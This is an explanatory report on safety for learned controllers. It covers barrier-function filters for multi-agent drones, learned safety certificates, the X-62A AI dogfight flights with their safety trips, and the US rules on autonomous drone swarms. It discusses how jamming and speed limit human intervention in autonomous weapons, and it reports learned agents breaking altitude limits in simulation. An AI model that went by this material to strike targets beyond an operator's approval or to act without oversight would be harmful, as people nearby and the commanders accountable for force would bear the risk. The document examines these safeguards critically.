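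In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) add such a filter to teams of drones trained together through MARL. They tested it in simulation and in laboratory flights with three small drones.

### How early the filter must act

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 3 m/s, and each can brake at 2 m/s². A drone with speed v and braking rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 2.25 m. The pair needs 4.5 m, so to stop 0.5 m apart, they must start braking while they are at least 5 m apart. With a delay of 0.2 seconds between measuring and braking, they close another 1.2 m, so the filter must act while they are at least 6.2 m apart.

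A control barrier function expresses this margin as a number, h. It is positive while the drones have room to spare, zero when they have only just enough, and negative when it is too late. For the head-on case, with distance d and closing speed w,

h = d − 0.5 − w²/8.

The last term is the braking distance at the pair's combined rate of 4 m/s². The filter then accepts only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

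where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and cannot shrink at all once it gets there. If h starts at zero or above and the drones always obey the inequality, h never becomes negative.

With γ set to 1 per second, the inequality requires a combined braking rate of at least 4(1 − h/w). The table applies this to drones closing at 6 m/s.

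| Distance | Margin h | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 6 m | None |
| 8 m | 3 m | 2 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0 m | 4 m/s² |

Suppose that at 8 m drone A's policy would hold its speed and drone B's would brake at 1 m/s². Their combined braking is 1 m/s² less than required. The filter chooses the pair of actions that meets the requirement with the smallest sum of squared changes. That sum would be 1² = 1 if A made the whole correction, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they shared it equally, so A brakes at 0.5 m/s² and B at 1.5 m/s². Each drone solves the same problem from the same data and carries out its own part of the answer.

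Drones can also swerve, so Choi and colleagues calculate h by reachability analysis. For each combination of relative position and motion, a program works out how close the pair would get if both manoeuvred to stay as far apart as possible, then subtracts the safety distance. In the head-on case without swerving, this gives the formula above. The calculation has to be done only once, before any flight, and took less than an hour on one graphics processor for a simulated air taxi.

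### Safe with each neighbour, unsafe with both

Now A and B are in a corridor too narrow for swerving, 5 m apart and closing at 6 m/s, so both must brake as hard as they can. Drone C is 1 m behind A and flying at 5 m/s, 2 m/s faster than A. A and C can still avoid each other if C brakes at 2 m/s² and A accelerates at 2 m/s², because they would then stop closing with 0.5 m between them. Each pair is safe on its own, but A cannot brake for B and accelerate for C at the same time.

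Specialists call such a situation a leaky corner. Choi and colleagues demonstrate it with three simulated air taxis. Every pair starts in a state from which it could avoid a collision, and two taxis with filters do so. When the third joins, the taxis come closer than the safety distance, although all three try to stay apart.

A reachability calculation for the whole group would find these situations, but it quickly becomes too large as aircraft are added. Five numbers describe a pair of air taxis, and a third taxi adds four more. With 50 possible values each, the number of combinations grows from about 300 million to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Designers of collision-avoidance systems for airliners avoid this problem by assuming that no more than two aircraft are in conflict at once, which air traffic planning normally ensures. Dense air-taxi traffic might not meet that assumption.

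A filter may also return an action when no safe one exists. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe states in which a drone is coasting towards an obstacle and no acceleration within its limits satisfies the safety constraint. Their filter then relaxes the constraint at a high penalty so that the calculation still has a solution. The resulting action can violate the constraint, so an operator would want a log of every time this happens.

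Filters can also leave drones stuck. If the policies steer both A and B straight ahead, the nearest safe action is always to brake, and the drones end up hovering 0.5 m apart. They satisfy the safety rule but never reach their destinations. Training that discourages closeness can have a similar effect. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL, an existing method that penalises a drone for approaching any safety limit. When three drones had to cross an area with four obstacles, at most 12% of drones reached their goals, because every route passed close to something.

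### Training drones to avoid crowding

In the three-layer method of Choi and colleagues, the learned policy proposes an action, a second component finds the neighbour with the smallest margin h, and a filter corrects the action for that neighbour alone.

The calculation always covers just one neighbour, so it offers no protection from the others. It also assumes that this neighbour will cooperate. If drone A's most urgent neighbour is B, but B's most urgent neighbour is C, then B's filter responds to C, and B may not brake as A's filter assumes.

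The designers therefore train the policy to keep drones out of crowded situations. They define a conflict range, beyond which a drone can stay clear of a neighbour whatever that neighbour does. They prove that a drone can avoid all its neighbours if at most one is inside this range. But the proof covers only one drone at a time, so two of that drone's neighbours may still get in each other's way.

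During training, a drone loses reward when two or more neighbours are within the range and getting closer. It receives no penalty for a single neighbour, because the filter can handle one. For the first half of training, the drones fly with neither filter nor penalty so they can explore freely. The designers then switch both on and gradually increase the safety distance from zero to its full value.

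The published conflict range for the small drones is 1 m, which looks too short. At their top speed of 1 m/s, two drones that meet head-on 1 m apart would come much closer than the 0.5 m safety distance, even if both braked and swerved as hard as they could. The filter accounts for neighbours up to 4 m away, so the short range affects the training penalty but not the filter.

### What the training improved

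Choi and colleagues compared nine methods of training the small drones, with 100 simulated episodes per scenario for each. The table shows four of these methods in a test where six drones each had to pass three waypoints. Crowding is the share of the logged data in which a drone had several neighbours within the conflict range.

| Training | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
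| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 29.2 s | 21.9% |
| Filter, no penalty | 2.33 | 28.5 s | 16.9% |
| Filter, penalty whenever it intervenes | 1.74 | 31.3 s | 6.9% |
| Filter, penalty for crowding (the proposed method) | 2.42 | 28.6 s | 15.1% |

All the policies flew with the filter on, and none of the six drones broke the safety distance. The policies therefore differed in how well the drones worked within the filter's limits. Penalising every intervention reduced crowding the most, but the drones became so cautious that they reached far fewer waypoints.

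Most of the improvement came from training with the filter. The crowding penalty added little, and in a test with three drones the policy trained without the penalty did slightly better, reaching 2.78 waypoints compared with 2.71. Every policy flew with the filter, so these tests do not measure how much time the filter adds compared with unfiltered flight.

The paper also compares its method with DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function, and with a filter based on a hand-designed barrier function. All three did well with four drones, the number used in training. With eight drones, the drones broke the safety distance in 9.1% of the logged data under DG-PPO and 8.8% under the hand-designed filter, but never under the layered method. The paper calls this a guarantee of 100% safety, but the test had only 25 episodes. A method that failed in 11% of episodes would have a one in twenty chance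 of completing 25 without a failure.

Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they turn slowly and cannot stop in the air. Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic around San Francisco Bay. A near collision here means two taxis were closer than the required separation of 1,500 feet (457 m). The percentages are again shares of the logged data, so readers cannot tell from them how many flights were affected.

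| Training | 8 taxis merging: travel time | Near collisions | 16 taxis crossing: travel time | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Proposed method | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The proposed method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with the policy trained without any safety measures. But in the crossing scenario, the two had almost the same rate of near collisions, and training with the filter alone more than doubled that rate. This may be partly because the taxis choose a new action only once a second. Two taxis approaching head-on at 110 knots each would get 113 m closer between decisions, a quarter of the required separation.

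In the hardware trial, three Crazyflies (palm-sized research drones) had to fly through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the proposed training and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others at the first waypoint, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to come round again. The paper gives one time for each policy, so the flights illustrate the benefit but do not measure it reliably.

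### Removing the filter after training

A joint filter, which considers the whole team at once, needs every drone's position and proposed action, and the number of drone pairs rises from 3 with three drones to 190 with twenty. Gadipudi and colleagues found that a joint filter took 0.3 milliseconds to run for three drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between commands. They therefore use the filter only in training and fly the drones without it.

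Switching the filter off after training can be disastrous. Without it, a policy trained by a standard method, soft actor-critic, had collisions in 98.3% of simulated episodes. The filter had corrected every dangerous action the policy proposed during training, so its training never included the consequences of those actions. This also matters to operators who intend to keep the filter, because a policy that has never caused a collision with the filter on may be very dangerous if the filter fails.

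To remedy this, they train the policy on the corrected actions that the drones carried out. They also train it to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision situations, which are missing from the training flights because the filter prevents them.

The resulting policies used only local observations and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three drones. A policy trained with three drones also avoided collisions in teams of up to eight, but teams of twenty had collisions in 3.3% of episodes on randomly arranged courses. In laboratory flights with three or five Crazyflies, all the drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 attempts.

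Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if the imitation error is small enough, a drone can cross its safety margin only by a limited amount. The proof applies to drones that can change velocity instantly. For drones with momentum, the error from using discrete time steps could take up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

### Learned safety certificates

Engineers can also train a neural network to act as the barrier function. *LEARN* (2025) describes this as a way to make filters less conservative. The learned function is called a safety certificate, but it certifies safety only if it satisfies the barrier inequality in every relevant state.

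*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one certificate for teams of any size. The certificate takes as input the states of a drone and its nearby neighbours, so the network does not have to grow with the team. The paper proves that a valid certificate of this kind keeps any number of agents safe, provided the agents start in a safe state and choose actions that satisfy the inequality.

The theorem does not show that the trained network is a valid certificate. Training pushes the network to satisfy the conditions in sampled situations, and simulations test the result. Manganaris and colleagues classify searching for counterexamples as weaker than verification. GCBF+ trained its network with 8 agents and tested it with more than 1,000. In the more complex simulations, the success rate was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for an earlier version. This is a large improvement, but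 a safety-critical use would need a far higher rate.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, also check the trained networks. Each agent has a barrier function for safety and a second function whose value must fall as the agent approaches its goal. A verifier of the kind used on the ACAS Xu networks searches for states that break these conditions. Any counterexamples are added to the training data, and training and verification repeat until the verifier finds none.

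The verifier works with discrete time steps and a learned model of how the agents move, so the conditions must hold with some room to spare. The allowance for the barrier function has the form

cT + Lε,

where T is the time step, ε is the largest error found in the motion model, and c and L depend on how quickly the functions and the agents' motion can change. The weak point is ε, because the team measures it only on a grid of states and the error may be larger between the grid points. In simulation they can compare the learned model with the true equations of motion. For a real vehicle, engineers would have to estimate the error from measurements.

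Training and verifying a platoon of three following vehicles took about 37 minutes. Six vehicles took two hours, and the attempt with 30 ran out of time. Zhou and colleagues then reuse the three-vehicle result for platoons of 30 and 300, but their theorem does not seem to cover this, because it requires each vehicle in the new platoon to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one. A proof that relied only on each vehicle's immediate neighbours might justify applying the result to larger platoons.

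| Method | What the proof establishes | Number of agents | Error allowed in the motion model | What rests on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered filter | Two cooperating agents keep their distance | 2 | None | Safety of larger teams: up to 16 simulated air taxis and 3 real drones |
| GCBF+ | A valid certificate keeps the team safe | Any | None | Whether the trained network is valid: over 1,000 simulated agents, and flights with real drones |
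| Reach-while-avoid certificates | The trained networks meet the safety and goal conditions | 3 or 6 following vehicles | Time-step error and the largest model error on a grid | Performance of four ground robots and a vehicle platoon, in simulation only |

### The simplex arrangement

The simplex arrangement, an older design from the 1990s, does not need a barrier function. A complex controller flies the drone most of the time, and a switch changes to a simple backup controller when the drone gets too close to the limit. Engineers verify the backup and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

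For the two drones flying head-on, the backup could be "brake at 2 m/s², then hover". Suppose the switch checks every 0.2 seconds whether the backup could still stop the drones in time if the learned policies did the worst possible thing until the next check. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.2 seconds would carry each drone 0.64 m and raise its speed to 3.4 m/s, from which it needs 2.89 m to stop. For both drones, plus the 0.5 m gap, that comes to about 7.6 m, so the switch must start the backup by the time the drones are that far apart.

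A barrier filter changes an action only as much as necessary, whereas the simplex switch discards it. The switch makes the backup easier to verify, but it can produce jerky flight or leave the drone alternating between two controllers with different aims. Similarly, the earlier version of GCBF+ switched between a controller that headed for the goal and one that avoided collisions, which left some agents deadlocked. It was not a true simplex design, because its safety controller was also a neural network.

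In a team, the drones' backup actions have to be safe together. If one drone suddenly stops and hovers in a busy corridor, the one behind needs enough room to stop too. A proof that one drone's backup action is safe therefore has to include assumptions about what its neighbours are doing at the time.

### What every filter depends on

The filter needs the drones' positions. In the flights by Choi and colleagues and by Gadipudi and colleagues, cameras in the room tracked the drones and a ground computer ran the policies. Outdoors, satellite positions can be wrong by a few metres. If each position could be off by 2 m, the measured distance between two drones could be 4 m too long, and the head-on pair would have to start braking at 9 m instead of 5 m. The policy and the filter usually use the same position data, so one error can affect both and their failures are not independent.

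The filter also depends on what the neighbours do. If B keeps flying at 3 m/s, A has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away just as fast, and the safe distance rises from 5 m to 9.5 m. Choi and colleagues describe a version that assumes the neighbour takes the worst possible action, but it intervenes much earlier, which makes gridlock more likely. Even that version needs the neighbour's true position, which hostile jamming could hide.

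An inaccurate model of motion has similar effects. If a heavy load reduces each drone's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the pair needs 6.5 m. If the filter still acts at 5 m, the drones would collide at a closing speed of about 2.4 m/s. The layered method also models motion in only two dimensions, so it does not avoid collisions by climbing or descending.

Finally, each aircraft needs a safe state to fall back to. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low, but then it needs a clear place to land. An air taxi flying on its wings cannot hover, so its fallback might be to circle. At the minimum speed and maximum turn rate in the simulations, the circle would be about 600 m across. The simulated corridors are 457 m apart, so a circling taxi could fly into traffic in the next corridor.

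## Learned pilots in combat aircraft: the X-62A flight tests

In December 2022 the US military let learned policies fly the X-62A with people aboard. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for experiments, and it is far larger than the palm-sized drones used to test the safety filters in laboratories. In September 2023 the military tried the learned policies in mock dogfights, each between one learned agent flying the X-62A and one human pilot flying an F-16. These test flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

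### The AlphaDogfight contest

Before the ACE flights, DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight. In August 2020, eight teams entered agents in the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest of one-on-one fights between simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the contest, trained its own agents by self-play, with each new version fighting stored copies of earlier ones. Once a version won often enough, the software stored a copy and began training the next. It selected strong opponents more often than weak ones, but kept the weak ones so that the agent did not specialise too narrowly.

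Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5 to 0, mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met.

The simulator made this easier than it would be in the air. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), which describes Lockheed Martin's agent, reports that the software supplied the opponent's position, velocity and orientation without sensor noise. The agents scored damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of their aircraft's nose, without firing a gun.

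A head-on attack also carries no physical risk in a simulator. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cross that scoring zone in 1.4 seconds and collide 0.3 seconds later. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

Lockheed Martin's team also found that the same network could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, but the agent acted 50 times a second and the differences built up. The team fixed this by cutting the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two. Test results from a laboratory computer may therefore not hold for the computer in the aircraft.

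### Why a dogfight is a two-agent problem

A win rate depends on both the policy and its opponent. Let V(π, μ) be the chance that policy π beats opponent policy μ. Testing π against 30 opponents gives 30 values of V. An enemy who has studied π will look for the μ that minimises V, and that minimum may be far below all 30 test values.

Lockheed Martin's agent trained against itself and 30 other opponents, some of which imitated rival teams. In the developers' final tests against three opponents, it won 62 to 65% of fights and lost 15 to 26%, but Heron's agent beat it easily. The human pilot adapted and, in the fifth fight, survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, though Heron's agent eventually won.

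An agent that beats the opponent it trained against can still lose badly to a different one. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot air hockey agent trained against a single opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained by self-play.

Self-play also helps in simulated air combat. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023) tested self-play agents against an agent trained without self-play, which they had not faced before. The self-play agents won between 574 and 758 of 1,000 fights, and did worst when their training opponents had been less sophisticated. But the opponents in self-play all come from the same learning process, so a foreign air force with different tactics would still be new to the agent.

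Safety depends on the opponent in the same way, because both pilots control the distance between the aircraft. An agent that keeps 1,000 feet away from a careful opponent may fail to do so against one willing to risk a collision.

### Twenty-one flights

The plan for ACE was to test agents in simulation, then on small drones, and then on full-size aircraft. Using the X-62A let the team skip the drones and save a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew their agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team had no major problems but found differences between the flights and the simulator. DARPA does not list these differences.

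Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the Air Force counts 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates all 21 to between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead places the 21 flights before the dogfights began.

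In the dogfights, the X-62A flew defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose with the F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first in-air dogfights between an AI-controlled F-16 and a human-piloted one.

The results are classified. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work, but he did not say whether he meant in simulation or in flight. Fortune (2024) reported that he rode in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024.

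### Limits and safety trips

The learned agent chose the manoeuvres, and conventional software and two pilots stood ready to stop it. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists two conditions for breaking off a fight: flying below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL says it also built the training rules into the software that connects each agent to the aircraft.

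A system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s runs underneath this and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft gets close to a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. This is a simplex arrangement with a person as the final backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis of another neural network for the X-62A, adds that experiments stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The analysis also assumes that the aircraft flies only in clear weather.

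Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says all of these tests counted as "low risk", no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. The trips also made the work faster. Because they do not depend on the agent, the team did not have to approve the aircraft again after each change. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A team could change an agent and fly it again within hours. Tennessee, by comparison, runs each new version of its speed-limit software open-loop for about a month.

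Safety pilots never had to disengage the agent in the dogfights, which is encouraging, but the published accounts do not give the number of automatic trips. A safety pilot could also be too slow in the most dangerous moments. Two jets flying straight at each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour close a gap of 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds and a gap of 1,000 feet in 0.6 seconds. Kendall estimates that the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to act, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. Safety at close range therefore depended heavily on how the team set up each encounter and on the F-16 pilot not trying to cause a collision.

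### Broken rules and corrections

Dogfight practice is dangerous for human pilots too. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, cited dozens of mid-air collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

The clearest figures on rule violations come from the 2020 simulator, where an agent lost if it went below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their agent in 300 fights each. Each version had two or three separately trained policies and another network that chose between them ten times a second. The training penalised low flight, but ten of the 13 versions broke the altitude limit at least once, and one did so seven times. When an opponent forced an agent too low too often, the developers took this as a sign that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. The version they entered in the final had no violations in its 300 fights, which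 is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

The published accounts of the later agents describe corrections but do not give the number of violations. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live flights. On early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a limit on closing speed that depended on distance, and the engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

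Training alone could not guarantee that the agent would obey a rule, as with the speed-limit signs, and Shield AI's stated aim was "near-zero safety violations". The Pentagon acknowledged that the team was testing compliance before there were methods for formally verifying such agents.

### How far the flights support a safety claim

The flights show that learned policies can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft, within set limits and under close supervision, but they do not give a useful estimate of how often such a policy would fail. A system that failed on 13% of its flights would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 21 without a failure. Even that weak bound on the failure rate assumes a single unchanged system, and this team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average.

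Combat would also remove several conditions that helped the agents in the tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that X-62A testing does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Without such sensors, the agent must get its opponent's position from another source, and an enemy would not provide it. APL has put agents in two-against-one fights, but only in simulation.

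Kendall argues that people can watch an AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because people are too slow. If he is right, the safety pilots who made the X-62A tests acceptable would not be a reliable safeguard in combat.

### Later tests with a pilot aboard

Safety trips end the test each time they activate. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried a less disruptive method on the X-62A, based on the control barrier functions used for drones. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and finds the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre.

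Suppose the jet is descending at 300 feet per second and the backup can slow the descent by 96 feet per second each second. The jet would lose about 470 feet before levelling off. If it is at 10,600 feet and the floor is 10,000 feet, the margin is about 130 feet. As the margin shrinks, the software gradually blends more of the backup's commands with the pilot's, until the backup has full control.

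In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But the pilot was human, and a learned policy might produce commands that no person would. None of the limits concerned the distance to another aircraft.

Aerospace America reports that in 2025 students at the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified and randomised simulations. The company reports over 100 test points on the X-62A. According to The Aviationist (2026), the company's statement does not make clear whether the engineers retrained the agents between flights. If they did, the later results would be weaker evidence of how well training in simulation alone transfers to real flight.

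Sweden has tested a learned agent in a fighter built for service. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E on three flights to practise combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, with a pilot aboard throughout. On the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Combat at this range gives a pilot more time to step in than a dogfight does, but it makes the agent more dependent on radar and other sensors.

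### Wingmen with nobody aboard

The US Air Force wants at least 1,000 uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. Their makers call them semi-autonomous, but that doesn't necessarily mean any of the control is learned. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that Anduril planned the first flight of its YFQ-44A as a fixed route that would start at the push of a button, with people watching from the ground. A conventional autopilot can fly such a route without any learned control.

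General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A by remote control in August 2025. It later added Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software, and a ground operator sent the aircraft mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* does not specify whether any part of Sidekick is learned.

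| Aircraft | Learned part | Conventional part | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, dogfights | Manoeuvres | Safety trips | Two pilots aboard |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Manoeuvres and firing cues | Basic flight controls | Pilot aboard |
| YFQ-44A, planned first flight | None stated | Preplanned route | People on the ground |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick | None stated | Autopilot | Operator on the ground |

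Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters by September 2026, although real teaming trials were still to come. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the aircraft had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. Neither event is evidence about learned control unless the makers disclose what the software was doing.

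A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president attributed the fault to a newly designed autopilot. Neither account attributes the crash to a learned policy.

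The crash still matters for learned control. When a safety trip occurs on the X-62A, a pilot in the cockpit takes over. An uncrewed wingman would have to rely on a remote operator, whose radio link an enemy may jam, or on its own autopilot. Engineers would therefore have to verify that autopilot before relying on it to catch a learned policy's mistakes.

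## Drone swarms and the US rules for autonomous weapons

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out one task together, directed by one person or a small crew. Armed forces want swarms because small drones are cheap, trained pilots are scarce, and shooting down some of the drones may not stop the rest. When learned agents flew the X-62A, pilots aboard could take over the controls. A person in charge of 20 drones can call off an attack if the radio works, but cannot fly them all at once.

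Small swarms have fought in Ukraine. Public accounts seldom establish that the drones learned to coordinate, as opposed to following rules that engineers wrote.

### What "swarm" can mean

A scripted formation does not need machine learning. Software works out every path before take-off. Light shows work this way, and some in China flew more than 10,000 drones at once in 2025. If one drone drops out, the others keep to their planned paths, leaving a gap in the picture.

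In a more flexible arrangement, one operator gives many drones a task, such as searching a valley, and software turns it into routes. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for many machines. If an entry uses a language model, that learned component interprets the instructions but may have no role in how the drones coordinate. Winning the prize would also be little evidence of safety unless the organisers published how many runs each entrant flew, how often a drone did something nobody had asked for, and whether anyone jammed the radios.

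Drones can also divide the work among themselves. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. People planned each mission, and the drones worked out which of them would strike and when.

Dividing tasks does not require learning either. Suppose drone A is 4 minutes from target 1 and 6 minutes from target 2, while drone B is 5 minutes from target 1 and 12 from target 2. In a simple auction, the drones exchange these times, and the drone with the shortest time gets that target. A takes target 1 and B is left with target 2, for a total of 16 minutes. If the drones can then trade targets, A takes target 2 and B takes target 1, which reduces the total to 11 minutes.

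MARL could replace the auction with a learned policy, which might cope better with wind, low batteries or enemy fire but might also depend on teammates behaving as they did in training. Makers often call both kinds of software AI. A drone may recognise vehicles with a neural network and still use a fixed auction to divide them among the swarm. To document learning, makers would have to state which part they trained, on what data, and whether it changes between missions.

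### Which swarms need senior approval

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

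The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones against five air-defence vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area of countryside and gives them half an hour to finish. Four drones go after each vehicle. Three drones then stop communicating, and the software divides the five vehicles among the other 17. The approval this swarm needs depends on what else the software is allowed to do.

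| What the software may do | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign drones among the five vehicles that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Search the square for other vehicles of the same model | Autonomous | Required |
| Intercept drones in a mass attack on a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |
| Disrupt enemy equipment without lethal or physical force | Autonomous | Not required |

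A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An update that lets the drones look for more vehicles of the same kind would therefore move the swarm into the stricter category, even with the same aircraft. A swarm that offers both modes counts as autonomous.

Where approval is necessary, senior officials give it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver.

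The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's testing rules are in another part and apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well. A swarm that only reassigns the operator's five vehicles would not need the review but would still have to go through the tests.

An operator may also have picked the five vehicles from a list that another program produced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have to examine the drones together with the program that made the list. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update of the definitions.

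### What the commander has approved

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

In the example, the commander has approved an attack on five vehicles and accepted some risk to people nearby. Reassignment can change that risk even though the targets stay the same. The replacement drone may approach over a village, carry a larger warhead, or arrive ten minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside the vehicle. The specification would have to state which changes in route, warhead and arrival time the approval covers and which need a new decision.

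If all 17 remaining drones get new assignments and the operator has a minute to check them, each check can take only about three and a half seconds. The commander therefore has to exercise most of the judgement before launch, when setting the limits. Testers could measure how much judgement operators can still exercise after launch by planting a dangerous assignment among harmless ones and counting how many operators catch it in time.

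### When silence looks like loss

A drone can detect that another drone's messages have stopped, but not whether it has crashed. Suppose the software treats a drone as lost after 10 seconds of silence and gives its target to another. If an enemy has only jammed the radio, the silent drone is still on its way, and two drones attack the same vehicle. The later one may arrive after the crew has surrendered or medics have come.

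Designers can prevent this by making each claim to a target expire. A drone that receives no confirmation for 8 seconds must give up its target, and the others wait 10 seconds before taking it. The two-second difference allows for clock errors and slow messages. But a jammer could then stop the entire attack by blocking the radio for 8 seconds, so a buyer who wants an effective weapon will press the designer to let the drones continue without confirmation.

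The directive allows a drone to continue an engagement if it can finish within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If jamming has also cut off the operator, the drone must end the engagement.

Jamming can also divide the swarm. If a group of 12 and a group of 8 lose contact with each other, each group will treat the other as destroyed and reassign all five vehicles. The result is two complete attacks, even though every drone follows its rule correctly. The directive calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include this double attack.

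### Tests against an opponent who adapts

The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. Developers therefore cannot excuse a mistaken attack by blaming enemy interference. Tests must show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

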